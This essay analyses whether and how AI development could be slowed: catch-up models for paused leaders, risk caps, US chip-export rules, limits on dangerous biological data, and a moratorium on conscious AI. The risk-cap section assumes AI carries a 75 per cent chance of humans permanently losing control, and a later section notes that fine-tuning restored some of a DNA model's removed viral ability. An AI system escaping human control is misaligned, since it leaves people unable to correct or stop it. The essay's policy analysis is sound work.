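Training a leading AI model takes a vast number of specialised chips, housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Governments can find such buildings, and few companies can afford them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, so it has become harder for companies to compete at the front of the field.

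By the same estimates, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance each year to about a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, the delay-window formula implies that a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost $5 million in a little over four years, and cheaper chips would shorten the wait further. Anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can skip the training.

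The expense of AI helps a government monitor the leading developers, but it delays everyone else from reaching a given capability by only a few years.

### Whether people could slow it anyway

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks people gave up on slowing AI too soon. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people who feared AI would happily spend 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed persuading others not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should adopt a particular measure, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

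Grace argues, partly from historical examples, that economic forces are less powerful than people think. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. These examples are weaker precedents for AI than they seem, because nobody was already earning billions of dollars from strep A vaccines or penicillin.

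Grace also argues that a machine likely to kill its makers has no private benefit, however profitable it looks. People everywhere avoid eating sand, with no treaty to stop them, because they know it would do them no good. If developers became convinced that a certain kind of AI would probably kill them too, they would need little further persuasion not to build it. But many developers now think they can make AI safe, or that the real danger is several models away, so they can expect to profit from the next model even while worrying about later ones.

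Maas is more cautious. The features that helped countries hold back from other technologies, such as a single owner and public aversion, seem to be absent or weaker in AI. AI also lacks many of the features that made it possible to ban certain weapons. Maas still wants to study restraint in case slowing AI ever proves necessary.

Public aversion to AI may be growing. The Milwaukee Sun mentions a "dramatic backlash" against the industry in the 2026 midterm elections. Public opposition could reduce the private benefit of AI, as with nuclear power.

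Opponents of delay have several objections, many of which Grace collected. One is that campaigners have most influence over careful companies and the United States, so they would mainly slow the developers they trust most. Another is that AI could cure diseases and reduce other threats to humanity, in which case people would die during the delay whom AI could have saved. Safety researchers may also learn most just before a dangerous system arrives, which would make extra years now less useful. Some people also think delay is futile because AI would still arrive a few years later.

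Grace's reply to the last objection is good. A delay of a few years could matter a great deal, though people tend to treat a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. The objections about lost cures and badly timed safety work are harder to dismiss, because they depend on how dangerous AI is and on what people would do with the time. The worry about careful developers depends partly on how quickly a rival could catch up.

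### How long a leader could pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up methods from the leader, which is called diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower gradually runs out of methods to copy, so it takes longer than six months to catch up.

In the simplest version, where research speeds stay constant, the catch-up time in months is

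T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio, at the moment of the halt, of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research. If diffusion closes 13 per cent of the gap a month and provides about four-fifths of the follower's progress, u is about 3.9 and the follower catches up after 12 months.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much diffusion they imply. Gan's more useful result is that the safe length of a pause depends on why the follower is behind. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and relied entirely on its own research would close the same six-month lead in 4.4 months.

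Both countries could pause together, but each would have to worry about the other cheating. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme can move faster the later it starts. A cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the other side has to notice and respond, even though neither country's AI has visibly improved.

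Frequent inspections could make up for the shorter time, but at some point they would cost more than the countries gain from the agreement. In Gan's example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, the agreement lasts about 25 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed an American and Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these.

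Gan assumed, without evidence, how much each country values survival and control, and presents the dates as illustrations, so these figures should not be read as forecasts. The claim that a pause gets harder to keep as chips accumulate is easier to believe. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would remove this problem, but chipmakers would then lose from it as well.

### Limits on risk and limits on delay

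Some people want to slow AI by capping its danger instead of halting it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) asks whether a government could limit the monthly risk of catastrophe and promise that no advance would arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival could not take the lead. Gan models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Following the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control.

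Without any safety research, the last model in the period would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If every chip were used for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and they would need at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule would allow both promises to be kept.

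One policy that might work is for developers to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so development would take an eighth of their chips instead of half, and they could use the rest for more safety research. The policy works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At 69 per cent, it reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent.

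However, customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose only 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, because the services become much more valuable later, but they lose all of it over the first two years. A company that owes $70 billion within a year could not survive that without help. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another version of the delay reduces the loss to about 4 per cent over five years, but customers still lose about half the value in the first two years.

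Other proposals set how developers divide their chips between uses, for example by reserving 25 per cent for safety research and 70 per cent for customers. A regulator can then predict how late each advance will be, but not how dangerous it will be. A cap on risk makes the danger predictable but not the delay, because developers have to wait until they have learned enough to stay under the cap. If safety research achieved nothing, moving more slowly would leave people exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

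A country that adopts a cap alone may even increase the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's two-country model, capping the leader's monthly risk raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent if the follower keeps racing. The cap slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up.

All these percentages depend heavily on the assumed 75 per cent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. At those levels, the same comparisons can still help in designing rules, but the case for making such a large sacrifice is much weaker.

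### The rule on remote access to chips

Governments have had more success restricting AI's inputs than its development. The United States limited exports of advanced chips to China, but there was leakage because Chinese companies could rent the same chips remotely from data centres in other countries.

A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there may pass them on. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt from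 the second requirement if the exporter reports the transaction.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said the rule would stop people from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions, and repeated its commitment to spreading American technology around the world (BIS, 2026). The rule is meant to slow one country's access to AI, much like the earlier pressure on ASML, and American companies remain free to build as fast as they can.

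It is too early to measure the delay, but Gan's model suggests that it might be short. In the model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. The comparison is rough because these policies would differ in cost and difficulty, but it suggests that a leader worried about its lead should focus at least as much on protecting its methods as on restricting chips.

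American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. Ten months later, the government tightened the rules on renting. A restriction on such a valuable product is likely to remain under pressure, because chipmakers want the Chinese market and security officials want to keep China behind.

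### Biological models and dangerous data

Selective delay is more promising for parts of AI that few people want. Biological models trained on data about dangerous pathogens are one candidate. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and can predict the effects of changing a sequence or suggest new sequences. Chan and colleagues worry that models with strong biological abilities may arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

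Biosecurity researchers have proposed restricting the small part of biological data that would teach a model how to make a pathogen more contagious, more deadly or better at evading immunity. Approved scientists could still use it in secure systems, and the rest of the data would stay open. Some developers already leave such data out. The Arc Institute, a research centre in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants when it trained Evo 2, a DNA model it released in 2025.

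Scientists who study these viruses and companies that design vaccines against them would lose the most, since a model that predicts how influenza will mutate could be very useful to them. Most other users would lose little. For example, a company that wants a better enzyme or a cancer drug does not need to know what makes a virus spread through the air.

These models don't fit the cost criterion well, because training one takes far less computing power than training a leading chatbot. Anyone with a modest budget can also take an open model and train it further on the viruses left out of its training data, whose sequences are often public. Researchers have restored some of Evo 2's missing ability this way.

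Data that nobody has collected yet is a better target than old sequences, because a restriction on old sequences would meet few of the criteria. Researchers can't tell how contagious a virus is from its sequence alone. They have to find out through slow experiments, often with public money and special containment, and few customers would pay for the results. A restriction on new data of this kind would therefore meet most of the criteria.

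In 2026 the limits on the models themselves were still largely voluntary. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large biological models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The July 2026 US funding policy mostly exempts purely computational research, but it bars federal money for many of the experiments that would produce the most dangerous new data.

### Systems built to be conscious

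Another candidate is AI designed to have conscious experiences. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. His main concern was suffering, because if one program could suffer, someone could copy it millions of times.

If researchers stopped trying to create consciousness on purpose, the only ones to lose money would be a small number of scientists and start-ups that study the mind by trying to build one. Companies that sell AI companions may want them to seem conscious, but a convincing imitation is worth as much to them as real consciousness, since customers can't tell the difference.

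Deciding what a moratorium should cover is much harder, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Some theories connect consciousness with features that are also useful, such as sharing information widely within a system or monitoring one's own thinking. If one of those theories is right, a company could create a conscious system by accident while making a better assistant, and a ban on taking that risk would restrict much of frontier AI. If consciousness requires a living body, the ban would be unnecessary because these systems could not be conscious.

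A narrower rule against projects that openly aim at consciousness would be easy to adopt and follow, but it would miss systems that become conscious by accident, which may be more likely. Metzinger's moratorium was still only a proposal in 2026. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on institutions that would decide what rights digital beings should have. That work would be useful even if a moratorium failed.

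### How AI could shorten every other delay

Even if governments don't slow AI, it may change how long they can delay other technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of thinking that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. They expect a century of progress in a decade, because total research effort will grow much faster once AI contributes about as much as human researchers.

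AI is doing more of the research at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. They think this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that years of advances take months. They also list reasons it might not, including shortages of computing power and tasks that are hard to automate.

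The $500 million technology in the earlier example, whose cost falls by 20 per cent a year, has a delay window of 21 years for a developer who has $5 million. If AI makes the cost fall ten times as fast, the window shrinks to about two years. But if half of the cost is laboratory work that AI can't speed up, the window is still more than 17 years, because the cost of that work still falls by only 20 per cent a year.

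AI's effect on each technology depends mostly on how much physical work remains. Creating a mirror organism would require extensive laboratory work, which offers some protection. AI could still weaken that protection by predicting which experiments will fail, so researchers need to run fewer. Dangerous software may require almost no physical work that would slow anyone down.

Faster research would also speed up protection, but not always by as much. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help people design both, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. If AI shortens the time until someone can build a new virus much more than it shortens the time needed to vaccinate a population, a delay that looks long enough today may end before the protection is ready.

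Because of these effects, slowing AI would also lengthen the delay window for many other technologies, which makes it more valuable than if AI's own risks were the only concern. Slowing AI is no easier as a result, because the companies selling it to researchers profit from the acceleration.

Governments would also have less time to notice that a delay was failing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through ordinary progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The American pathogen policy is reviewed every four years, and at that speed 40 years' worth of progress could happen between reviews.
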